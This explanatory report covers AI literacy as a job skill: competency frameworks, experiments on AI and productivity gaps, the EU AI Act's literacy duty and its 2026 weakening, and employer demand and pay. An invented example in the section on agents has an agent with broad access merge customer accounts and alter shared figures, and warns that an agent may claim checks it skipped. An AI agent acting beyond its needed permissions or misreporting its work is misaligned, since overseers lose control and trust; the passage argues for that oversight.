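# AI literacy as a skill requirement for workers: what it means, how it is measured, and whether it changes who gains from AI tools

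## What is AI literacy, and how could it change who gains from AI?

AI literacy is the skills needed to use artificial intelligence (AI) tools effectively and judge their output. A worker who has it can tell a chatbot what a report is for and who will read it, notice a wrong figure in the draft, and recognize which tasks the tool shouldn't be used for. Governments and employers increasingly ask for it. The U.S. Department of Labor expects every worker to need a baseline level of AI literacy, but there is no agreed test of whether someone has reached it.

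The usual case for teaching AI literacy is that AI tools narrow the gaps between stronger and weaker workers, that skill with AI determines who gains from the tools, and that training in this skill changes who gains. People often treat these three claims as one, but any of them could be true while the others are false. For example, a tool might help weaker workers so reliably that nobody needs skill to use it, or skill might matter a great deal but be hard to teach in a two-day course.

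### Where the term comes from

Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020) gave an early definition that later work still cites. It describes AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents, from university syllabuses to opinion polls, to find out what AI experts think non-technical people should know and what those people already believe about AI, rightly or wrongly. The paper came out two years before ChatGPT, when most people met AI inside other products, often without realising it. The first competency on the list was therefore telling which technologies use AI.

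*Conceptualizing AI literacy* (Ng, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 peer-reviewed articles and divided AI literacy into four areas: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating with it, and ethical issues.

Official definitions came later. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *AI literacy* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, covers awareness of AI's risks and possible harm as well as its informed use. The framework the U.S. Department of Labor issued in February 2026 focuses more on work. It defines AI literacy as the competencies for using and evaluating AI responsibly, and it emphasizes generative AI, which writes text or produces images on request.

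### Using AI and building it

None of these definitions requires the ability to build an AI system. Long and Magerko thought programming was necessary for AI developers but not for most people who deal with AI in daily life. The U.S. Department of Labor likewise places "managing and building AI systems" beyond the baseline and says that directing an AI well takes no coding.

Labour statistics often use similar terms for the more specialised ability to develop AI systems or make advanced use of them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines "AI skills" this way, giving programming machine-learning algorithms as an example, and estimates that about 1% of workers have them. It also counts an "AI workforce" of people who could develop and maintain AI systems. *Changing landscape of skills in the age of AI* (Bardak, 2026), a review for the European Training Foundation, an EU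 agency, found estimates of the AI workforce ranging from 0.3% to 5% of employment, depending on method and definition. The professional network LinkedIn avoids this confusion by keeping separate lists for "AI engineering" and "AI literacy", with no skill on both. A headline about a shortage of AI skills may therefore refer to specialists and have little to do with an accountant who uses AI to draft a letter.

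### Why employers care

AI tools have become very capable. An AI assistant is a chat-based system that answers requests and drafts work for a person. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with files, a browser or code under limited supervision. People steer both with prompts, the instructions or questions they give the system. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can take over jobs such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, researching a subject online and installing and testing software. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026, and in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* OpenAI promises professional work that matches industry standards. Models still fall short on real jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning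 research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard for an employee. Such work is valuable to someone who can find and fix its flaws, but a liability if someone forwards it unread. The flaws are also getting harder to find. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's newest model often expert and thinks its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Employers therefore want to know how well a person does real work with AI and whether they can trust the result. Existing credentials do not show this, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*.

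### Substitutes and complements

Whether AI tools help weak or strong workers more depends on whether they substitute for workers' existing skills or complement them. A tool substitutes for a skill when it does work that used to require the skill, so that having the skill matters less. A spell-checker, for example, makes it less important to spell well. A tool complements a skill when people who have the skill get more out of the tool, as an experienced accountant does from a spreadsheet.

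Earlier technologies often favoured the highly educated. David Autor has suggested that AI could let people with little formal training do work that used to require extensive training, while Daron Acemoglu expects effects that may be more modest and less equal (both discussed in Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*).

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker's total input to a task as x = e + h(s, a), where e is effort, s is skill, a is how much the AI can contribute, and h is the way skill and AI combine. Output rises with x. If the tool is a pure substitute for skill, h is a sum, s + a. If neither skill nor AI helps without the other, h can be a product, such as √(sa).

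In an invented example, two workers have skill of 4 and 16, and the AI improves from 1 to 4 while both work as hard as before. With the sum, their inputs rise from 5 and 17 to 8 and 20, a gain of three for each. With the product, their inputs rise from 2 and 4 to 4 and 8, so the skilled worker gains twice as much. A worker with no skill gains nothing with the product, however good the AI becomes.

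In Aouad and colleagues' basic model, workers choose how hard to work, and a better AI replaces effort as well as skill. Part of the help from AI can therefore make work easier instead of increasing output.

A single tool can also make one skill matter less and another matter more. An AI assistant reduces the need for writing skill by producing clean prose, but it gives an advantage to people who can tell whether that prose is true. Its effect on the gap between two workers therefore depends on which skill they differ in. The assistant may close most of the gap if one of them writes badly but knows the business, but it may widen the gap if one of them cannot check a figure. AI literacy may be a skill that AI makes more valuable, and Aouad and colleagues use the term in roughly that way, to mean a person's ability to make good use of what the AI supplies.

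### What counts as a narrower gap

Suppose one worker writes 10 reports a week and another writes 20. An AI assistant adds 10 to each. They now write 20 and 30, so the gap is still 10 reports, but the faster worker used to produce twice as much and now produces only one and a half times as much. Has the gap narrowed? By subtraction it has not, and by division it has. Other invented cases come out differently:

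| Effect of the AI | Slower worker | Faster worker | Gap in reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Adds 10 to each | 20 | 30 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Doubles each worker's output | 20 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Adds 15 to the slower, 10 to the faster | 25 | 30 | 5 | 1.2 |

The right measure depends on the question. If an employer pays by the report, the difference between two workers' earnings depends on the absolute gap, which stays the same when each produces 10 more reports. A manager who wants to know how many slower workers it takes to replace a faster one needs the ratio. Percentages can mislead. In the row where each worker gains 10 reports, the slower one gains 100% and the faster one 50%, so a researcher can truthfully write that the slower worker gained twice as much, although the absolute gap between them has not changed.

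Many experiments measure work by a grader's marks because it has no natural unit like reports. Researchers often express differences between groups in these experiments in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. If essays average 60 points with an SD of 10, many score between 50 and 70, and a group that scores 5 points higher is 0.5 SD ahead. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher-scoring group beats about 69% of the other group.

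AI may reduce the spread of scores, which makes the same gap look larger when measured in standard deviations (SD). A 5-point gap is 0.5 SD when the SD is 10, but 1 SD when the SD is 5. Cruces and colleagues avoided this problem by using the SD among less educated participants who worked without AI for all comparisons. By this measure, more educated participants scored 0.548 SD higher when neither group had AI. A maximum score can instead make AI seem to narrow the gap more than it does, because people already near the maximum have little room to improve. Cruces and colleagues also checked for this and found that scores with AI still varied.

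### Three kinds of evidence

Comparing workers who use AI with workers who do not provides only weak evidence of AI's effect, because keen or capable people may adopt it first. In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide who gets the tool. With enough people, the groups are otherwise similar on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference in results to the tool.

Some experiments randomise access to AI. Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem in reply to an email from an imaginary boss, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. They recruited people with more and less education, so they could compare the gap between the two groups with and without the tool. The comparison is direct evidence on whether AI narrows gaps, but it doesn't show whether AI literacy matters, because less educated people who gain a lot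 may have needed no skill with the tool or may already have had enough.

Other studies measure AI literacy and test whether it is a moderator, a characteristic that changes how much people gain from a treatment. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend three days learning how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work. They randomly assigned some students to use only ChatGPT and the others to use anything except large language models. They also rated the students' "AI interaction competence", meaning skill at writing precise prompts, checking the answers and refining them. Students with more of this competence gained more from ChatGPT. In symbols, the gain from AI is β + δL, where L is a person's AI literacy and δ is the extra gain associated with each additional point of literacy.

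The lottery randomized access to ChatGPT, but not skill at using it. The skilled students may also have been more curious or more careful readers, and either trait could have produced their larger gains. So δ shows a correlation between skill and gains, and doesn't predict what would happen if a course raised a student's L. Among the same students, preference for studying with AI and skill at it had a correlation coefficient of only 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that students who preferred it tended to be somewhat more skilled, with many exceptions. Also, 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and 9 out of the group with it, so those who stayed in each group may have differed in other ways.

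Anand and Idan nevertheless advise firms to give staff short training in the competence, though their experiment included no such course. They varied whether novices with ChatGPT had a roadmap of topics, an extra hour of study a day and permission to study together.

To find out whether teaching AI literacy changes who gains from AI, researchers have to assign the training at random. Half of a workforce takes a course in AI use, the other half takes an unrelated course or none, and everyone then works with the same AI. Random assignment splits curious people and careful readers about evenly between the groups, so a difference in output comes from the course. Ideally, some people from each group also work without AI, because a course that teaches careful checking might improve reports whether or not people use AI.

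A course that works may still leave the gap between workers unchanged. The two report writers produce 20 and 30 reports a week with AI. If the course adds 5 for each, they are still 10 apart. If it adds 8 for the slower worker and 2 for the faster, they end up at 28 and 32. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the course's effect between groups of workers. That takes about four times as many people as finding the average effect, if the difference between the groups is as large as the average effect itself. A course that changes nothing is even harder to interpret, because the skill may not matter or the course may have failed to teach it. Researchers can tell which only if they tested the skill before and after the course.

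## Which competencies count as AI literacy at work?

Teaching or testing AI literacy requires first deciding which skills it includes. A government department, international organisations and two professors have each published a list. The lists differ partly because they are intended for different groups of people, and several are for schools.

### A list for workers

In the United States, *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* divides AI literacy into five content areas. It says workers should understand roughly how AI works. A model answers from statistical patterns in data, so the same question can get different answers, some of them confident but wrong. Workers should also know what people use AI for at work, such as drafting documents, transcribing audio or forecasting. They should be able to direct a tool by explaining the purpose and audience of a task,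 supplying the relevant data and asking for changes until the result is good enough. They should check the result for false claims, missing steps and a poor fit with its purpose. Finally, they should use AI responsibly, which includes keeping confidential data out of it, following the employer's rules and being accountable for the work they hand in.

The Department adds seven principles for teaching these skills. Trainers should let people practise on real tasks, fit the teaching to their industry, and combine it with human skills such as judgement and communication. They should also address obstacles such as poor internet access or little experience of computers, and offer routes to more advanced training. Managers and careers advisers need preparation so that they can help others. Course material should be easy to update, because new tools appear every few months. One suggested exercise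 has workers compare an AI's output with their own earlier work, which teaches them to judge both.

The U.S. Department of Labor issued the framework on 13 February 2026 as "voluntary guidance" for state workforce agencies, job centres, community colleges and similar bodies. Unlike the EU's legal duty, it does not bind employers. The Department calls it a starting point that it will keep revising, and warns that employers may have to define for themselves which AI skills a role needs and at what level.

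### Lists for schools and colleges

The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is for primary and secondary education. It has 19 competences in four groups:

- Engage with AI (seven competences) includes noticing where AI is at work, deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what it produces, and comparing how much energy different systems use.
- Create with AI (four) is about developing one's own ideas with AI's help and respecting other people's copyright.
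- Manage AI (four) is about dividing work between people and AI.
- Shape AI (four) is about evaluating AI systems and improving them.

Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, with a classroom exercise for each. In one exercise, the teacher names everyday tasks, and for each task pupils stand in the corner that matches their view: AI should do it alone, AI should help, a person should do it alone, or they can't decide. They defend their choice and can switch corners if someone persuades them. A sales team could do the same with its own tasks.

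UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, also wrote for schools. *AI Competency Framework for Students*, by Miao and Shiohira, lists 12 competencies at three levels (understand, apply and create) in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. In *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*, UNESCO's New Zealand commission describes a human-centred mindset as understanding and asserting one's own agency in relation to AI.

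*The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025), written for higher education, defines "AI fluency" as working with AI effectively, efficiently, ethically and safely. It divides fluency into four competencies. Delegation is deciding what work to give to AI, and description is explaining to the AI what you want. Discernment is judging how useful its outputs and behaviour are, and diligence is taking responsibility for what you do with it. Anthropic, which sells AI models, helped develop the courses that teach the framework. Some people use "fluency" to mean a higher level of skill than literacy, while others use the words interchangeably.

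Delegation is the most distinctive of the four. The HEA (2025), Ireland's higher-education authority, divides it into two parts. The first is knowing the goal well enough to split a task into parts for the AI, the person, or both. The second is knowing what each tool can and cannot do.

### What the lists share and where they differ

| List | Written for | How AI works | Ethics | Knowledge of the job | Deciding not to use AI |
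|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Labor | Workers and their trainers | Vocabulary and a rough mental model | Confidential data, workplace rules, accountability | Workers need it for checking, but it is not a content area | A brief mention under workplace uses |
| OECD and European Union | School pupils | Includes how data affects a model | In all four groups, including bias and energy use | Pupils draw on school subjects | A competence of its own |
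| Miao and Shiohira | School pupils | Two of the four areas | An area of its own | No area of its own | Belongs with human agency |
| Dakan and Feller | College teachers and students | What each tool can do | Part of diligence | Understanding the task, under delegation | Part of delegation |

Every list includes both some understanding of AI and some responsibility for how one uses it. The lists differ most in how far that responsibility extends. The Department's examples of responsible use mostly concern what could cause trouble for an employee or employer, such as leaked data, broken rules, plagiarism or unreviewed decisions. The school lists also cover harm to people outside the workplace, including the unfair results that biased data can cause.

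Howell (2026), in *Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace*, approvingly calls the American framework "unashamedly instrumental". Howell argues that people already use and misuse these tools at work, so there is no time to reform teacher training and school curricula first. But the list is so narrow that a recruiter could follow all the Department's examples of responsible use without checking whether an AI ranking of applicants treats women and men alike.

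The competency lists written for schools cover more technical detail than most jobs require. Pupils who reach the advanced level of the OECD and European Union competences can evaluate how the size and biases of a dataset affect a model. That would help someone choosing software for a bank, but someone who drafts letters may benefit more from knowing that an AI assistant sometimes invents references.

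None of the lists includes knowledge of the job as a separate competency, but much of the checking depends on it. The Department treats this knowledge as something workers already have, and advises trainers to stress that AI is more useful to people who know their subject. Howell makes a similar point about doctors, who still have to edit an AI's record of a consultation and check that the treatment plan suits the patient. Two workers with the same AI literacy may therefore get very different results from the same tool.

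The OECD and European Union treat deciding whether to use AI as a separate competence. Rowe (2026), announcing the final version of their framework, writes that refusing AI or limiting its use can be a responsible and informed choice. Dakan and Feller include this decision in delegation, which UT Austin's *The AI Fluency Framework* defines as covering "whether, when, and how" to use AI. The Department wants workers to learn where human input remains essential, but does not give this its own heading. This matters because a worker who skips the decision may prompt and check carefully on a task that should never have gone to the AI.

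### One report, four kinds of skill

The lists of competencies overlap too much to separate into distinct skills. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed 24 publications, mostly about measuring competent AI use, and sorted their content into four domains: knowledge and use, checking claims, calibrated reliance, and control of agents. An invented example shows how a worker can fail in each domain. An analyst at a furniture company has to write the quarterly sales report for the board and may use an AI assistant.

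The first competency is knowledge and use. An analyst writing a quarterly sales report needs to know that an AI assistant can't see the company's sales figures unless someone supplies them. A good prompt includes the right spreadsheet and specifies a two-page report for board members. An analyst without this knowledge types "write our quarterly sales report" and gets a polished template, perhaps with made-up numbers. Another mistake is uploading the full customer list, including phone numbers, to a tool the company hasn't approved.

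Suppose the prompt was good, and the draft begins by claiming that sales rose 15% thanks to the September discount. The company's furniture sales did rise from £4.0 million in the previous quarter to £4.6 million. But furniture sales in this example are seasonal, so the board normally compares a quarter with the same one a year earlier, when sales were £5.0 million. By that comparison, sales fell 8%. Nothing in the spreadsheet shows that the discount affected sales, either.

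An analyst who is weak at checking claims recalculates the 15%, finds it correct and moves on. A better analyst looks for the evidence behind each statement and separates the figures from the assistant's explanation of them. Here checking draws on knowledge of the business, because someone who didn't know that sales were seasonal would have little reason to look at last year's figures.

Failing to check AI output can be expensive. Howell reports that an academic at the University of Sydney found made-up citations and footnotes in a report the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. The firm had used AI without checking its output, and it lost up to 300,000 Australian dollars in fees.

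Checking everything takes time, so the analyst also needs calibrated reliance, which means deciding how much to rely on the assistant for each part of the report. It might be sensible to accept its wording and chart layouts after a quick look but check every total against the spreadsheet. The analyst might explain a bad month in the northern region without the assistant, because the reasons came up in phone calls with customers. An analyst who relies too much sends the draft unread, while one who relies too little rewrites good paragraphs and recalculates sums the spreadsheet has already done, and may finish later than without AI.

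Checking AI output and knowing when to rely on it are easily confused. An analyst may be excellent at finding errors but spend the afternoon checking the spelling and ten minutes checking the forecast. Trust in AI is not itself a skill. Verí argues that appropriate reliance depends on whether people's trust changes with evidence of how well the system performs, and whether their actions match the risk of the task. A person who trusts AI a great deal may be right to trust it with the charts and wrong to trust it with the forecast.

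### What agents add

An AI assistant gives its draft to a person, and nothing else happens until that person acts. An AI agent could open the sales database, combine the regional figures, save the report to a shared folder and email it to the board. By then it may be too late to reject a bad result.

The analyst therefore first decides the agent's scope and permissions. The agent needs to read the sales records and write to one folder of drafts, but it doesn't need to change the records or send email. An analyst who gives it full access may find that it has merged customer accounts that looked like duplicates and altered figures that the finance team also uses. This would be a failure even if the report were perfect. For this reason, Verí argues that assessors should look at permissions, tests and other traces of the work as well as the final answer.

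The second task is to review the agent's plan before it acts. If the agent proposes to add up all orders in the quarter, an analyst who reads the plan notices that the total would include cancelled orders and corrects it in a sentence. An analyst who doesn't read it may discover the mistake only after the agent has built twelve charts on it. A plan can also go out of date. For example, the agent may find that the northern region moved to a new database in August, so its September orders are missing from the old one. The analyst then has to stop and plan again.

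When something goes wrong, the analyst can let the agent continue, narrow its task, go back to an earlier version, start again or ask someone more senior. Going back to a copy saved before the mistake can be quicker and safer than continuing to correct the agent in the same session, which is often tempting but can leave cancelled orders in some tables and not in others. Recovery is much easier if the analyst saved a copy beforehand.

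Finally, the analyst has to check that the agent did what it reports. The agent's statement that it compared the totals with the finance ledger isn't evidence that it did, so the analyst can open the ledger, compare a few totals and look for a record of the check, including any part that failed or that the agent skipped. Verí also recommends separating the reviewer from the maker, since someone who has followed the agent's reasoning may repeat its mistakes. A user running several agents at once has to keep their work apart and decide in advance how to combine it.

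Some evidence for this list comes from software development, where people have supervised agents in real work. Verí draws on Dhanorkar and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The interviews describe what skilled people in one occupation do, but they don't show that the same habits improve a sales analyst's reports. Verí presents the list as a proposal because no validated test covers all of it.

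The older lists contain less about agents, though Dakan and Feller do include "agency", which means setting up AI to act on a person's behalf later. In the OECD and European Union list, advanced pupils set checkpoints and change who does what when the work goes off course. The Department of Labor left managing AI systems out of its baseline, which was reasonable for chatbots but fits less well now that ordinary products can update customer records.

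### Is this one skill?

"AI literacy" arguably covers too much to name a single skill, and Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) accept much of this objection in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*. People apply the term to a schoolchild learning about algorithms, an accountant using a chatbot and an operator overseeing a credit-scoring model, and no single definition captures all three.

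They respond by varying the requirement by role. Everyone should know what AI is, which systems their organisation uses and the general risks, such as made-up output. People who work with an AI system should also know how it fails, how to verify its output and when to pass a problem on. Those who oversee high-risk systems, such as a credit-scoring model, need to recognise malfunction and bias and know when to override the system. Because the requirement depends on what a person does with AI, a senior executive may need less AI literacy than a junior loan officer.

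This answers how much AI literacy each person needs, but it doesn't make AI literacy a single skill. Someone may be quick with prompts and careless with facts. Velasco and colleagues themselves point out that a workforce trained to produce good output may still fail to recognise when a model's output is misleading. Verí keeps the four domains separate, because one person can know a great deal about AI and rely on it badly, while another can safely supervise an agent in a familiar routine without being able to explain how it works. A total score could hide these differences. Verí suggests requiring a pass in each domain that a task involves, so that a high mark for knowledge could not make up for giving an agent permission to change records it only had to read.

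Verí's review doesn't settle whether the four domains are separate skills, which is an empirical question. People who check claims carefully may also be the ones who set permissions carefully, in which case a single score would lose little information.

Much of AI literacy at work is arguably ordinary professional competence under a new name. A good analyst would have caught the misleading 15% in a junior colleague's draft, and managers set permissions and review plans for human staff. But knowing where a particular AI tool tends to fail, and what to check as a result, is new even for someone who has supervised people for years. Managers learn over time which colleagues to trust with what, and a hesitant or muddled draft often shows that its writer didn't understand the subject well enough. An AI's prose can be just as fluent where it is wrong, and its strengths don't follow the pattern a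 manager would expect from a person.

The umbrella term is still useful for describing a course or a government programme, but it is too loose for a claim about effects. "AI literacy raises output" could mean that better prompts save time or that better checking prevents expensive mistakes, and a course might achieve one without the other. The Department of Labor's documents also divide the skills differently. The full framework puts revising the AI's output under directing the AI, while the one-page summary, *U.S. Department of Labor's AI Literacy Framework*, puts it under evaluation.

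## Who requires AI literacy, and do employers pay for it?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI to attend to the AI literacy of their staff. The EU weakened this duty in July 2026 but kept it. The U.S. Department of Labor's framework is voluntary. Most other pressure on workers to become AI literate comes from employers, and it is harder to establish how much employers want the skill and whether they will pay for it.

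### Whom the EU's duty binds

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in the course of its work. The definition of a deployer, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the official text, is very broad. A Lisbon estate agency whose staff write property descriptions with an AI assistant is a deployer. Someone who uses the same assistant to plan a holiday is not, because the Act exempts personal use. An American company can also come under the Act if people in the EU use the output of its system.

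The duty covers employees and anyone else who operates AI on the organisation's behalf, such as a freelancer who uses it to write the agency's advertisements. The duty applies whatever the system's risk, as the compliance website Agent Liability EU points out. The Act's heavier duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, but Article 4 also applies to an ordinary chatbot.

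The Act's definition of AI literacy concerns informed use and awareness of risks, and has little to do with productivity. Staff at the estate agency might write twice as many descriptions with the assistant and still fall short of the definition because they don't know that it sometimes invents details, such as a second bathroom. Colleagues who understand this risk could meet the definition even if they work slowly. An employer who advertises for "AI skills" probably wants speed as well.

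### What counted as sufficient

The original Article 4, which SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces, required organisations to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Act set no threshold, but organisations had to consider what their people already knew, how they would use the AI, and whom they would use it on. The sufficient level therefore depended on the job. Someone who used AI to rank would-be tenants needed to know more than a colleague who wrote property descriptions with it, because a mistake in ranking could lead to an applicant being wrongly rejected.

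Article 4 did not prescribe a course or a certificate. The European Commission published answers to common questions about the duty in May 2025, and in October the Dutch data protection authority recommended four steps: identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate. Both appear in a timeline by SAIG, a website about complying with the Act in the Netherlands. The Dutch steps cover how to run a programme, but each organisation must decide how much each worker should know.

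National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act, and SAIG says their powers to supervise organisations start on 2 August 2026. The Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves any penalty for breaching Article 4 to national law. SAIG says such breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act's list for that tier of fines does not include Article 4. SAIG expects authorities to treat poor AI literacy mostly as an aggravating factor in a wider case.

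### How the EU changed the duty in 2026

The new wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and two other laws. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| | From 2 February 2025 | From 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
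| Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, to their best extent | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Each worker's level | Sufficient for the person's role and context | Organisations need not guarantee any specific level |
| European Commission and member states | No task under Article 4 | Help organisations, especially small ones, with practical examples from the Commission |
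| European Artificial Intelligence Board | No task under Article 4 | Recommend common objectives |

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a credit-scoring tool, and one of them doesn't understand that the score can be wrong. Under the old text, a regulator could ask whether the bank had done its best to bring that officer up to a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new text, the regulator can ask what the bank did to help its loan officers learn, and whether that help suited their experience and the tool. The officer's ignorance is no longer enough to show a breach. But an annual video about chatbots for all staff would still be hard to defend, because it doesn't address what loan officers do.

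Lawmakers gave their reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation. They argued that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. They also argued that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for organisations whether or not it is legally required. The point about small firms is reasonable. With no agreed test, a café with six employees and one chatbot would have struggled to work out what level was sufficient, and to prove that everyone had reached it. The point about strategic priorities is weaker, because a legal duty matters most for firms that wouldn't otherwise train their staff and adds little burden for the rest.

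The case for a strict duty is that the people most at risk from careless use, such as rejected tenants and borrowers, have no say in how much training an organisation gives its staff. A weaker duty to take measures is also easy to satisfy on paper. But the original duty applied only "to their best extent" and never promised a result, so changing "ensure" to "support" made less difference than the wording suggests. The German training provider AI Campus, which has an obvious interest in keeping the duty, welcomed the outcome. Its *EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that lawmakers adjusted the duty when they could have removed it.

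The new objectives may also write some of the problems with competency lists into law. The recital suggests that the Commission and member states could draw on the EU's general digital competence framework and on the AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, which was not meant to describe jobs such as a loan officer's.

The stricter text applied for almost 18 months, but national authorities could not enforce it during that time. Their supervisory powers began six days after the weaker text took effect.

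### Other requirements

Article 26 of the AI Act sets a more demanding rule for high-risk systems, requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This rule would matter more than Article 4 for the bank's credit-scoring tool. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations, and the deal negotiators reached in May 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027.

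The UK government's AI Skills Boost programme offers workers free courses and aims to reach 10 million of them by 2030, but it does not oblige employers to train anyone.

### What large employers expect

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers in 55 economies about the skills they need. AI literacy ranked first among core skills for 2027, and 82% of employers expect its use to increase by 2032, a higher share than for any other skill.

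According to webindia123's *AI literacy emerges as top workplace skill* (2026), a news agency story about the report, 53% of employers called AI literacy a core skill, just ahead of the 52% who named "AI, automation and data application", which is closer to building and deploying AI. Their expected growth is also similar, at 82% and 80%. Employers in the survey are therefore about as likely to want people who can use AI as people who can build with it. Resilience and flexibility came next with 46%, and seven of the ten leading core skills are non-technical. Only 13% chose programming, down from 17% in the previous edition.

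These are percentages of employers, and each employer counts equally, however many AI-literate staff it wants and however large an increase in the use of AI literacy it expects. So "82%" doesn't mean that 82% of jobs will require AI literacy, or that demand will rise by 82%. The question was about use inside organisations, but news coverage often calls this "demand", which suggests vacancies and pay.

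The respondents are senior. The previous edition, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), surveyed chief executives and the heads of personnel, learning and strategy at leading global employers. They decide on budgets, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. But they may know less about what a branch manager looks for in an applicant, and their firms are much larger than the typical employer. They also lose nothing by predicting that AI will matter more in 2032.

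### What job advertisements count

Job advertisements are closer to a real decision than survey answers are, because an employer who adds a requirement may lose applicants. The World Economic Forum's *New Economy Skills* (2025) reports that about 34% of US job postings mention technology literacy, while 2% ask for AI and big data skills, mostly in technology-intensive industries. These figures look very different from the survey's.

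The main reason for the difference is that the 2% consists mostly of specialist jobs, not jobs that involve using an AI assistant. Researchers usually produce such counts by searching the text of advertisements for a list of terms, so the result depends on the list. In an invented example, a search for "PyTorch" or "machine learning" would find an advertisement for a data scientist who knows the machine-learning software PyTorch, but miss one for an accountant who is "comfortable drafting client letters with AI". A search for "AI" would find both, but it would also find a receptionist's job at a company that describes itself as "a leading AI firm".

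Job advertisements also omit skills that employers take for granted. Few advertisements for office jobs mention the ability to use email, for example. If AI literacy became equally ordinary, advertisements could stop mentioning it even as it became more necessary, so a fall in mentions would not show whether employers needed it less or had begun to assume it.

Counts over time have a similar problem. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, cite an estimate that demand for AI skills in the United States and Britain roughly tripled between the mid-2010s and the mid-2020s. Chat-based assistants were rare for most of that decade, so much of the increase was probably in demand for people who build AI systems.

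Nordqvist (2026), in *AI job skills are expanding alongside demand for technical expertise*, summarises a dissertation by Nurlan Musazade at Åbo Akademi University in Finland on what employers ask for in data and AI jobs. Jobs with "AI" in their titles were more likely to ask for tools based on large language models and for skills in connecting them to a company's workflows. Programming, machine learning and data storage remained central across the occupations, and Python kept appearing alongside other requirements. Employers seem to be adding the use of new AI tools to the technical skills they already asked for in these jobs. The study doesn't cover occupations outside data and AI, such as accountants or estate agents. Nordqvist also notes that an advertisement lists what an employer asks for, which may differ from the work the new employee does.

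### Why an advertised premium is misleading

Vacancies that require AI skills advertise pay about 20% higher than comparable ones, according to research by Bone and colleagues that Stephany and colleagues cite. Even if that figure is exactly right, it does not measure the raise a worker would get for learning to use AI.

One reason is that AI skills are more common in jobs that pay well anyway. Suppose there are 100 vacancies in a town, for software engineers at £60,000 and office assistants at £30,000, and AI skills make no difference to pay in either job:

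| | Software engineers | Office assistants | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies that ask for AI skills | 8 | 2 | £54,000 |
| Vacancies that don't | 18 | 72 | £36,000 |

Vacancies that ask for AI skills pay 50% more on average, but an office assistant who learned to use AI would still earn £30,000. The observed pay gap is τ + b, where τ is what the skill adds to the pay of people who have it, and b is how much more these people would earn than others if nobody had the skill. Here τ is zero, so b accounts for the whole £18,000 gap.

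Comparing vacancies for the same occupation removes this error. Researchers can also compare jobs in the same region with the same educational requirements, and the 20% figure is meant to describe comparable jobs. But they can only adjust for what is in the data. Firms that ask for AI skills may be more profitable and pay everyone more. Stephany and colleagues point out that workers with AI skills may be more motivated or adaptable, or may have gone to better universities.

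Following the same worker over time controls for traits that stay the same, such as having gone to a better university. It still can't separate the effect of a new skill from other changes at the same time. People often learn a tool when they are about to change jobs, and the new job may be the reason for the raise.

A wage premium can also shrink as more people acquire a skill. Stephany and colleagues attribute the current premium for AI skills partly to scarcity and partly to how well those skills combine with many others. If governments succeed in training millions of workers, the part due to scarcity should fall, and later learners will gain less than the first ones did.

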